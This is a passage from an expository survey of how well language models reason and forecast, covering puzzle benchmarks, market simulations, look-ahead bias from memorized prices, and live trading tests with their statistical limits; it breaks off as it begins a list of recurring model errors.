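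The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks. Output limits explain much less of the failure, because it began at seven or eight disks, far below the limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which no answer was cut off. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks.

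Lawsen's programs show that the models could produce the procedure. The models may have recalled it, because standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out. Whether they recalled it hardly matters to a user who only needs the solution, because a computer that runs the program will make all 32,767 moves correctly.

A collapse in accuracy doesn't by itself mean that a model lacks the rule. Suppose that a model makes each move correctly with probability q, independently of the others. Then

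P(all moves correct) = q^(2ⁿ − 1)

If q, the chance of getting each move right, is 99.7%, the model solves 91% of puzzles with five disks, 46% with eight and 5% with ten. A small, constant error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate was not constant. With ten disks, it made more than 100 correct moves before its first error, and with 12 it failed before the 50th move, although the early moves are no harder. Its reliability at each step evidently depended on the size of the whole puzzle, which would not affect a model that simply applied the procedure.

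In River Crossing, the length of a solution is a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless his own agent is there too. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested mostly failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only 11 crossings. In tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with boats for two, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. With that boat, two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the model can repeat this until everybody is across, which takes 197 crossings. Gemini did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, which has no such simple routine.

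In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* extended the design to nine kinds of puzzle and to newer models, including GPT-5 Pro. It again reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, which it attributes to errors that compound as the solution gets longer. Similarly, a model may be able to state an order book's matching rule and apply it to one order, but lose track of the book after several hundred.

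### Problems without a stored solution

Scores on old exam questions can overstate what a model can do. Shojaee and colleagues found that models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 AIME, although human contestants did better in 2025. One explanation is that the 2024 questions and their solutions were in the training data. Researchers have therefore written new problems and kept them private, or chosen problems that nobody has solved.

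ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best score of any leading model at the release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and returns its actions to the game.

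The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models. The 37-point gap shows how much a result can depend on the software around a model. On an ability-based account of understanding, the two scores belong to different systems, even though both systems use the same weights.

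Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026 and reduced the set from 50 to 43. Those corrections could explain only part of the gain.

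Epoch AI has also given models 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models solved two in a run with a fixed budget. Since professional mathematicians had not solved these problems either, the 66 failures aren't evidence that the models can't reason. The two successes are informative because the models can't have recalled the proofs, unless they appeared in old papers that everybody had overlooked.

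A sceptic can still attribute part of these gains to practice. Once a test is public, developers can train models on similar games or problems, and a model may recombine methods it has seen. This objection is weaker than the claim that models repeat stored answers. Human mathematicians also recombine methods they have learned, and a player who works out the goal of an unfamiliar game has acquired information that was in no training text. By late 2026, recall of stored answers is no longer enough to explain what the best models can do.

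### Why these gains may not carry over to markets

Progress has been fastest where software can check an answer. A game records whether the player has won, a FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, and a program can verify a proof written in a formal language. Developers can use the same checks for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to use methods that have led to correct answers, including methods that are rare in ordinary text.

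This would explain why models can do research-level mathematics and still make elementary mistakes elsewhere. How hard a task is for people matters less than whether developers can produce many examples of it and mark them correctly. Developers have also enlarged their models and given them more time to work on each answer, so other explanations are possible.

Market forecasts are much harder to mark than sums, which a checker can show to be wrong after one attempt. In the earlier example, a company has an even chance of winning a contract. If it wins, a checker that looks only at the price will reward a model that was certain of a rise and penalise one that gave the correct probability of 50%. Better scoring rules reward accurate probabilities, but only over many forecasts. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 600 independent forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who is right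 55% of the time from one who tosses a coin.

Developers cannot easily produce those forecasts either. They can generate unlimited new arithmetic problems, but there is only one history of share prices, and many shares rise and fall together, so a thousand forecasts made on the same day may contain little more information than a few dozen. A model rewarded repeatedly on that history can learn what happened in it instead of how markets work. A simulated market can generate unlimited histories, but a model trained on them learns the rules that the programmer chose. Shojaee and colleagues' method depends on a simulator that can check every step, and they warn that such precise checking may not be feasible in less structured fields.

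Some financial tasks, such as calculating the price of a bond at a given yield or copying a figure from a company's accounts, are as easy to check as arithmetic. There is good reason to expect the recent gains to extend to these tasks, but less reason to expect them to extend to questions about what would have happened without a particular trade, because software cannot check the answers.

Training on mathematics could still help with such questions indirectly. A model that has learned to keep track of conditions and look for its own errors may also make fewer mistakes when it analyses a company. A high score on FrontierMath does not establish this effect, so researchers have to measure it on market tasks, for instance using real data with the names and dates removed.

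## Controlled tests of market reasoning

Unlike the networks trained only on order-book events, language models are trained on a great deal of text about markets, so they may answer a question about a market from memory. In a controlled test, researchers choose what information the model receives and change one part of it at a time, for example by removing names and dates.

### Option dealers and gamma

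A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and a put option gives the right to sell one. Dealers who sell options usually don't want to bet on the share price, so they hold shares to offset the options. How many they need depends on the option's delta, the amount its value changes when the share rises by $1. Gamma is the amount delta changes for the same $1 rise.

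Suppose that a dealer has sold calls on 1,000 shares, with a delta of 0.50 and a gamma of 0.10. A $1 rise would cost the dealer about $500 on the calls, so the dealer holds 500 shares, which would gain $500. Once the price moves, the delta changes and the dealer has to trade again:

| Share price | New delta | Shares the dealer needs | Dealer's trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by $1 | 0.40 | 400 | Sells 100 |
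| Stays the same | 0.50 | 500 | None |
| Rises by $1 | 0.60 | 600 | Buys 100 |

This dealer is "short gamma" and pushes the price further in the direction it has already moved. A dealer who had bought the calls would make the opposite trades and dampen the movement.

Regan and Xie (2025), in *Inferring Latent Market Forces*, tested whether a language model recognises this mechanism in real data. They used options on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on 242 trading days in 2024. For each day they calculated the net gamma exposure

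GEX = Σ Γᵢ × OIᵢ × 100 × S²

where Γᵢ is the gamma at each strike price (the fixed price in the option), OIᵢ is the number of open contracts, 100 is the number of shares per contract and S is the fund's price. Puts count as negative. On the usual assumption about which options customers buy and which they sell, a negative total means that dealers are short gamma.

To stop the model from remembering particular days, Regan and Xie replaced each date with "Day T+0" and the fund's name with "INDEX_1", and removed references to news. They then asked, "Do you detect any structural market mechanics?" They tested each of the 242 days with three descriptions of the mechanism, and the model reported a pattern in 519 of the 726 tests (71.5%). They report that the market then behaved as predicted in 91.2% of these cases, and conclude that the model understands the mechanism.

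The sample cannot support this conclusion because gamma exposure was negative on all 242 days, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Nobody knows how often the model would have reported the same pattern on days when dealers were long gamma. The model did score 100% when the prompt included the label "negative gamma", but that prompt did not let it answer that there was no pattern.

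The 91.2% figure is also doubtful. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives a success rate of 41.6%, and Regan and Xie do not explain the difference. One criterion was that the fund's price moved by more than 0.3% the next day, which can easily happen without dealers contributing to it.

Their example of a correct explanation even reverses the trades, with dealers who are short gamma selling after rises and buying after falls, which would dampen price movements instead of amplifying them. They report that all the model's explanations were correct, but if they marked the explanations against this example, they gave the model credit for making the same mistake.

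Removing names and dates is still a useful precaution, because a model is then less able to recall what happened on a famous day. But the data included the fund's price, which narrows down the date for a model that remembers past prices. The prompt also contained the term "gamma exposure", and commentary on options often links negative exposure with larger price swings. A model can repeat that link without knowing what dealers do. A better test would include days with positive exposure and ask what dealers will do after a rise. It would also reverse the sign of the exposure while keeping everything else the same, which changes the correct answer from buying to selling.

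### Markets where the researcher knows the value

Researchers can also build a market in which they know what the asset is worth. Economists have run such markets with people since the 1980s, and prices often rise far above the asset's value and then crash. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) repeats one of these experiments with language models as the traders. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14.

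A share is worth 14 throughout. Over a round, 14 in cash grows to 14.70, while a share pays an expected dividend of 0.70 and is still worth 14.

Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models. In each model market, 20 copies of the same model traded. The distances below are the square roots of the average squared errors they report.

| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 | What the price did |
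|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

All six models traded much closer to the true value of 14 than people did, but only two stayed near it throughout. When the six models traded with one another, prices stayed near 14 in two markets and formed a noticeable bubble in the third. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that prices in its markets, where the true value was also 14, rose above that value in the early rounds and later fell back. Language models therefore do not always produce smaller bubbles.

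The instructions also make the right price easy to guess. They state the buy-back price several times and warn that shares bought for more than 14 near the end may lose money, so a model could have priced the shares correctly by repeating a number from its prompt. People received similar instructions, so this does not explain why the models did better.

Paying 14 is not always the best choice either, because a trader who expects others to pay 20 in the next round can profit by buying at 17. A better sign of rational forecasting is errors that follow no pattern, since a trader who noticed a pattern could correct for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept prices closest to 14, but it was one of the two models whose error in one round most often helped to predict its error in the next.

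In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a more realistic market with a working order book. The traders are copies of GPT-4o with different roles, such as value investor, market maker or speculator. The expected dividend is $1.40 and the interest rate is 5%, so a share that pays dividends forever is worth $1.40 / 0.05 = $28. Two of his experiments have no buy-back and differ only in the starting price. The price rose towards $28 when it started at $14, but when it started at $56 it was still far above $28 after 15 rounds.

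Many of the traders' own estimates of the share's value also stayed high in the second market, although the dividend and the interest rate were the same. Traders who applied the formula would have got $28 both times. Some of the difference may come from the roles, because two of the eight traders were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic. The rules also banned short selling (selling borrowed shares), so traders who thought the price was too high could sell only the shares they already had. An example prompt in the paper shows a price falling from $56 to $28 in the first round, so the result may depend on the run or the mix of traders.

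Lopez-Lira found that the traders kept to their roles even when this lost them money. A model told to buy undervalued shares and sell overvalued ones may behave like a textbook investor simply because it follows instructions. These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may trade differently.

### Telling a recalled formula from a working one

Finance textbooks teach students to divide the dividend by the interest rate, and economists have published many papers about these experiments. A model will trade near 14 whether it works out the value of a share or recognises the exercise. Recognition is a real possibility, since Centaur, the model trained on psychology experiments, kept giving the original answers after researchers had changed the instructions.

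To separate the two, a researcher could change the experiment so that the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose that the experimenters buy back the shares in the first market for 20 instead of 14. With n dividends still to come, a share is worth

Vₙ = 14 + (20 − 14) / 1.05ⁿ

| Dividends still to come | Correct value | Dividend divided by interest rate | Buy-back price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.39 | 14 | 20 |
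| 10 | 17.68 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 | 19.71 | 14 | 20 |

A model that recalls the usual formula will price the share at 14 throughout, and one that copies the number in its instructions will price it at 20. Only a model that discounts the future payments will produce the prices in the second column.

But discounting is a textbook method, and it doesn't show how other traders would react to a purchase. To test whether a model can predict that reaction, the researcher could add a trader who buys 5,000 shares regardless of the price, and ask the model how far the price will rise and whether it will fall back. No textbook contains the answer for this market. The researcher can find it by running the simulation many times with and without the extra buyer, which isn't possible in a real market. Lopez-Lira's software already includes traders programmed always to buy.

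If the other traders are copies of the model being tested, it may predict them well only because they respond as it would. The test should include traders that run on other models or fixed rules, and preferably people.

### Questions with a missing premise

Someone who understands how to value a share should also notice when the interest rate is missing. In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this by removing a necessary premise, such as the accounting standard or the valuation method, from exam-style finance questions. In one version, they also replaced the expected answer with "none of the above" and checked whether the model's explanation identified what was missing.

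GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly chose "none of the above" in 89.1% of the 367 English questions but identified the missing premise in only 20.7%. Its average stated confidence was 95.7%. Fin-R1, a much smaller model trained for financial reasoning, chose the right option in 84.5% and identified the missing premise in 42.5%.

As in the gamma study, the same answer was right every time, so a model that favours "none of the above" would score well without analysing the question. The explanations are better evidence, and they suggest that correct refusals to choose were often not based on an understanding of what the calculation needs.

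The results are less clear when the expected answer is still among the options. With a premise missing, GPT-5.1-mini's agreement with the answer key on the English questions rose from 80.6% to 89.0%. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model guessed the assumption they had in mind, but some of the altered questions may still have been answerable.

### From a news event to the rest of the market

Real markets have no buy-back price against which to check an answer. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, therefore check a model's account of a market by whether it helps to forecast. Their test, LUCID, uses 937 news events reported by *The Guardian* between September 2018 and December 2025:

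1. A model receives the headline and summary of an event, along with the past 63 trading days of 20 financial indicators, including share prices in different industries, gold, oil, the dollar and government bonds.
2. It draws a causal graph, with arrows from the event to the indicators it affects directly and from those to others. Each arrow has a positive or negative sign and a short explanation. The model also chooses whether the effects last for 7 or 15 days.
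3. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, forecasts the indicators over that period from the 63 days of history alone.
4. It then forecasts them again with the graph added. Numbers replace the indicators' names, and the forecasting model sees neither the news nor the explanations, so only the arrows and signs can help.

Zheng and colleagues divide the forecast error |ŷ − y| for each indicator in the graph by that indicator's standard deviation over a fixed period, then average the results. A second measure compares the typical value and spread of the forecast's daily percentage changes with those of the real changes, across all 20 indicators. The table shows the effect of adding each model's graphs, and a minus sign means an improvement.

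| Model that drew the graphs | Change in average error | Change in mismatch of daily movements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +3.95% | −2.40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.86% | +6.12% |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.90% | +3.34% |
| Qwen3-32B | +3.32% | +0.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.51% | +3.65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.72% | +6.89% |

No model's graphs improved both measures, and graphs from four of the six models raised the average error by more than chance would easily explain. The models may also have read about how markets reacted to many of these events, which should have made the task easier.

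Two controls help explain the one clear reduction in average error, which came from Llama-3.3-70B's graphs. In the shuffled control, the researchers kept the shape of each graph but moved the indicators to different places and chose the signs at random. In the mismatched control, they used a graph that the same model had drawn for another event. If any graph helped, perhaps by making forecasts more cautious, these would have helped too. Both did worse than Llama's real graphs, by more than chance would easily explain, so the real graphs contained some information about the particular event. GPT-5's real graphs raised the average error, and one of the controls raised it by less, only 1.69%, though the margins of error overlap.

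A good graph could also fail to improve forecasts because the forecasting model cannot use it. To test this, Zheng and colleagues built reference graphs for 150 events from the prices that followed each one. The reference graphs reduced the average error by 13.56%. Shuffled versions raised it by 12.09%, and mismatched ones had almost no effect. These results show that the forecasting model, Qwen3.8-27B, can use an informative graph.

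But the reference graphs contain part of the answer. Their first arrows point to the two indicators with the largest surprises on the first day after the event, and the signs show which way each one moved. Nobody could have known this beforehand, however well they understood the market. There was also far more error to remove in the calibration, where the average error without a graph was 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 in the main test.

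The calibration therefore does not show how much a correct graph drawn in advance would help. The arrows give a direction but not a size. In the paper's notation, the price history also runs up to the date of the event, so prices may already reflect much of the news. If they do, even a correct graph describes movements already in the history. A simulated market would allow a fairer calibration, because the researchers could give the forecasting model the true graph and measure how much it helps.

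The models' explanations are more direct evidence of weak reasoning, at least for the smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B explained its arrow to gold with "Investors seek safe-haven assets, increasing gold demand" for 87 events. One was Russia's announcement in February 2022 that it was withdrawing some troops from the Ukrainian border, which an analyst at the time cited as a reason for weaker gold demand. For another event, the model wrote that the dollar would strengthen but gave the arrow a negative sign.

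Llama-3.1-8B repeated an earlier explanation word for word in 58% of its direct arrows, GPT-5 in 12.5%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 0.05%. But 83% of Gemini's direct arrows went to the same three indicators. Those indicators may actually respond to most kinds of news, or Gemini may have reworded the same few ideas.

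## Forecasts and trading before and after the training cutoff

Investors usually backtest a trading method, meaning they test it on past prices, before they risk money on it. Backtesting can mislead if the method uses a language model that has already read about the period. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) gives the example of Nvidia. Suppose someone asks a model to forecast Nvidia's share price as if it were January 2023. The model predicts a steep rise and explains that demand for AI chips will grow. But its training text probably included articles saying that the shares surged that year because of the AI boom, so it may be recalling the rise rather than forecasting it. Researchers call this error look-ahead bias.

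Keeping later data out of the input, the usual precaution in finance, is not enough with a language model, because the later information is in the weights. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, illustrate this with a 2007 newspaper article about housing. A model trained only on text from before the article might call it optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 crisis might call it negative. Later information can distort forecasts and judgments of tone, risk or importance. Tasks such as copying a company's name or a reported figure out of the article are usually safe, because the answers don't depend on what happened later.

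A model's training data contain nothing from after its training cutoff, so the model cannot have memorized the outcomes of later events. The clearest tests therefore compare its performance before and after that date.

### Remembered prices

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, for economic figures and share prices on particular dates. In the simplest version, the prompt contained only the question. In another test, they showed it only the headlines from one front page of *The Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date.

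| Question | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Daily close of the S&P 500: average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Daily close of the S&P 500: correct direction of change | 80.6% | 45.7% |
| Monthly US unemployment rate: average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Headlines: correct year | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Headlines: correct month and year | 90.4% | 20.7% |

GPT-4o correctly predicted four out of five daily moves in the index, but only for days that its training data could have covered. A trader who could forecast future moves that accurately would soon be extremely rich.

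Whether a model gets the direction of a move right is better evidence of memory than the size of its error. When the researchers supplied the closing prices of the previous two days, the average error after the cutoff fell to 0.64%, almost as low as the 0.50% before it. The index seldom moves by much in a day, so repeating yesterday's price gives a small error. With those two closing prices, GPT-4o got the direction right on 80.8% of days before the cutoff and 54.4% after it.

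Its recall of month-end share prices from before the cutoff was uneven, with an average error of 0.37% for Meta but 36% for Apple, which has a much longer history. Share splits may explain part of the error for Apple. Databases often restate old prices after a split, so a model that recalls the restated price will appear to be wrong about the original.

### Hiding the date and the company

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later years may not stop it from using that knowledge. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%. The model was right 97.6% of the time before this artificial cutoff and 98.0% after it. For quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time, though this figure covers at most six quarters.

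A model may also be unable to follow such an instruction exactly, because it cannot identify precisely what was public on a given day. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the dates of economic releases only roughly, sometimes missing them by several days.

A lower score would not have proved that the instruction worked either. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may come from forecasting without the later knowledge or from imitating what forecasters said at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can distinguish these cases using only the model's answers. The same difficulty arises when developers retrain a model to forget later events, since retraining may only stop it from revealing them. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) proposes suppressing the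 model's memories while it runs. This avoids retraining, but an outsider would still find it hard to check that no memory remained.

Another remedy is to remove names, dates and numbers from the text, as Regan and Xie did with their options data, but this often fails with longer documents. In one case, software replaced every name, place, date and figure with a label in the opening statement of an earnings call, where a company's managers discuss its results. The remaining text was mostly general talk about production delays, retail sales and design centers, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. It also identified the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it gave the right quarter and year 93.2% of the time.

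Masking can still be useful for short texts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues cite a study by Glasserman and Lin (2023) in which headlines without company names produced better forecasts than the originals, even for dates within the training period. If memory were the main influence, removing the names should have made the forecasts worse. The names apparently interfered with the forecasts by bringing in the model's general associations with the company.

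Researchers can also check whether memory contributed to a set of forecasts. Benhenda describes a test by Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) that uses the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text to estimate how familiar the text is. If forecasts are more accurate for familiar texts, memory has probably helped. Finding no such pattern is weaker evidence that memory didn't help, because a model can learn how a company's year ended from training texts other than the article in the prompt.

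### Trading returns on both sides of the cutoff

Benhenda measured the effect of memory on trading. He used AI Hedge Fund, an open-source program in which copies of a model play different kinds of analyst and a portfolio manager combines their advice. At the start of each month, the program divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. He ran it on two six-month periods in which buying the five shares and holding them earned about the same, 25.3% and 24.8%. The excess return is

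α = R(model) − R(buy and hold)

in percentage points. He also tested simple rules that involve no language model.

| Trader | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.73 | −1.04 | −21.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.27 | +4.02 | −15.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.81 | −3.42 | −17.23 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.02 | +7.32 | +1.30 |
| Rule: hold the recent winners | +7.96 | +5.75 | −2.21 |
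| Rule: hold the recent losers | −4.62 | −15.40 | −10.78 |
| Rule: hold shares in a rising trend | −27.78 | −17.84 | +9.94 |

The training data end in December 2023 for both Llama models and in July 2024 for DeepSeek 3.2, so all three could have been trained on text about 2021. DeepSeek could also have been trained on text about the first weeks of the second period. The three models' excess returns fell by 15 to 22 points from 2021 to the second period, as one would expect if they had partly memorized which shares did well in 2021.

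But the rules don't use memorized data, and their results also changed by as much as 11 points between the periods, so some of the models' decline could come from differences between the two markets. Five shares and two periods are too few to separate the effect of memorization from that of the market precisely. In Benhenda's results, the larger Llama model beat the smaller one in both periods, although he claims that larger ordinary models do worse after the cutoff.

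Pitinf-Large is the largest of three models from PiT-Inference, a commercial supplier. All three had stable results, but the rule of holding recent winners did about as well as the best of them. Benhenda gives their "effective temporal cutoffs" as January 2020 but doesn't explain how the supplier achieved this, so it may not have trained them only on text from before that date.

Kelly, Malamud and colleagues trained models in that way for *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, using a trillion tokens of dated web text to build a new version for each month from 2013 to 2024. The June 2015 version was trained on nothing written after that month, so a researcher can test it fairly on July 2015. The largest model has 4 billion parameters. Kelly and colleagues report that the performance gap between such models and ordinary ones narrows as the models grow.

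A model of that size is still much less capable than a larger one. In *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, an article on Risk.net, Jeff Shen of the investment company BlackRock says the approach is like training a model to the level of a high-school student. A good backtest of a small dated model also proves little about the much larger model an investor would want to use.

### Live trading

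Live tests avoid the problem because nobody has written about the outcome yet. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025), the live test with the most models among these studies, had 21 models manage imaginary portfolios for 50 trading days between August and October 2025.

Each day, a model received the latest prices and news and decided how to divide its money among cash and the stocks of 15 large US companies. In a second portfolio, it bet on ten questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. A contract there pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 15 cents implies a probability of about 15%.

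All 21 models gained money on shares, between 1.8% and 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 of them lost money, and the worst lost 58%.

Yu and colleagues compared these results with LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two chat answers. The rank correlation with returns, which would be 1 if the orders matched and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.054 for shares and −0.38 for Polymarket. They conclude that general ability does not translate into trading performance. But with 21 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.43 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the data are compatible with a moderate relation or with none. They also write that models trained to reason did not outperform the rest, although one reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, had the second-highest return on shares.

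To test whether the models were trading at random, the researchers recalculated the returns as if each decision had taken effect days late. On Polymarket, delays reduced returns by about 2%, so the models were responding to current information. For shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

In late October 2025, a contest called Alpha Arena gave leading models real money to trade. Pan and Liew (2026), in *Learning to Trade Like an Expert*, ask whether profits in such a contest come from general competence or only from a good fit with the market at the time. Their simulation suggests that market conditions matter a great deal. They ran models through 150 episodes of 25 trading days, using prices from 2010 to 2025, and let them trade with borrowed money. In rising markets, DeepSeek-V3.1 gained 45.8% on average, compared with 21.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 10.5% for GPT-5.1. In falling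 markets, it lost 14.5% while the other two made money. A single contest held in a rising market would therefore have made DeepSeek look like the best trader of the three. The models may have remembered some of these prices, so the returns are not a reliable measure of skill.

### How little a short trial proves

The usual measure of trading performance is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a safe investment by the risk:

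S = (r̄ − r_f) / σ

Here r̄ is the average annual return, r_f is the return on a safe investment such as short-term government debt, and σ is the standard deviation of the annual returns. If government debt pays 4%, a fund that earns 14% a year on average with a standard deviation of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

Over T years, chance alone makes the average return vary with a standard error of σ/√T, if the years are independent. The t-statistic, which is the excess return divided by its standard error, is therefore

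t ≈ S × √T

Researchers commonly treat a t of 2 as the point where luck becomes an unlikely explanation. Setting t = 2 gives T = (2/S)², which is four years for a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and sixteen for 0.5. A trader whose true ratio is 1 still has only about an even chance of reaching t = 2 after four years, because luck can lower the result as well as raise it.

GPT-4.1 had the best record on shares in LiveTradeBench, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.64. The test lasted fifty days, about a fifth of a trading year, so the t-statistic was only about 1.2. Both figures also compare its returns with those on government debt. Beating investors who held the same 15 shares would be better evidence of skill, because they would have taken similar risks.

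Comparing many models makes the best result even less convincing. A trader without skill has about a 2.3% chance of reaching t = 2 by luck. Among 21 such traders with independent results, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.023)²¹ ≈ 0.38

and the best of them will reach a t of about 1.9 on average. To bring the risk of a false success back to 2.3%, the best of 21 would need a t of about 3.1.

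| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years to t = 2 (one model) | Years to t = 3.1 (best of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 38 |

The models in these contests buy many of the same shares, so their results are not independent and the correction is somewhat too strict. A larger problem is that developers replace their models every few months, so no model is likely to remain in use long enough to establish a Sharpe ratio of 1.

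### News and forecasting tournaments

Tests with many separate forecasts can produce evidence faster. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) had a model judge whether news headlines from after its training cutoff were good or bad for a company's shares. In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) cite this study as evidence that ChatGPT's scores can predict returns better than scores from traditional providers.

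Accurate forecasts after the training cutoff are stronger evidence of forecasting ability than a good backtest, because the model could not have read about the outcomes. Economists would expect such forecasts to be possible if prices take time to absorb news. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a study of news headlines in which the predictions worked best for bad news, for small companies and within two days of publication. Small companies' shares are often expensive to trade, so an accurate forecast may not produce a profit.

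Knowing the news is much less useful for predicting the market as a whole. Zhang and Zhang describe an experiment in which a wealth management firm showed people the next day's front page of *The Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on the S&P 500. The participants were right 51.5% of the time, but about 45% of them lost money and 16% lost everything. The same news can move prices either way, since strong employment figures may raise share prices when investors fear a recession and lower them when they fear higher interest rates.

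Forecasting tournaments measure the ability to forecast separately from the ability to make money. Entrants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, and the organisers often mark each answer with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A tournament can include hundreds of questions on unrelated subjects, so its results depend less on how one market performs than a trading record does. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) similarly tests models on official economic statistics, by asking them for estimates before governments publish the figures.

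A model with a good Brier score may still be unable to profit from its forecasts, because market prices may already reflect the same information. The models' losses on Polymarket therefore show that they traded badly against the market's prices, but do not show that their forecasts were worse than chance.

### Ten months of Spanish shares

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, who work for Spain's securities regulator, ran a longer live test from April 2025 to January 2026. On the first trading day of each month, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score all 35 companies in the IBEX 35, Spain's main share index. They then simulated buying the five with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest.

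They used three kinds of prompt. In the first, they asked only which shares would beat the index. In the second, they specified twelve measures, such as the price-to-earnings ratio, and how much weight to give each. For the third, a person reviewed the answers to the second and had the model correct its mistakes. The table gives averages across the four services.

| Prompt | Monthly return above the index | t-statistic | Correct on whether a share would beat the index |
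|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 0.18 | 55.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 2.24% | 2.16 | 57.9% |
| Detailed instructions and human correction | 3.04% | 2.45 | 57.1% |

These are the most favourable live results for language models in share trading discussed here, and with detailed instructions the models achieved them without human help. But with only ten monthly returns, a t-statistic must reach about 2.26, instead of the usual 2, to be significant at 5%, and 3.25 to be significant at 1%. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report four results as significant at 1%, but none reaches 3.25. They also report that human correction produced significant returns for all four services, but only Gemini and Perplexity reach 2.26. Four of the twelve combinations of service and prompt reach it, more than chance would usually produce, though all twelve traded the same shares in the same months.

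The percentages in the last column are also hard to judge. If a few large companies drove the index up, most shares would have lagged it, and a program that always predicted underperformance would have been right more than half the time.

The benefit of human correction is uncertain. It raised returns but slightly lowered the share of correct predictions. Reviewers were supposed to use only information from before the first trading day, but reviews sometimes continued after that day, so the reviewers may have seen how prices had moved. Their corrections, like a model's predictions, could therefore be subject to look-ahead bias.

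Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also catalogued the errors that kept recurring in the models' answers:

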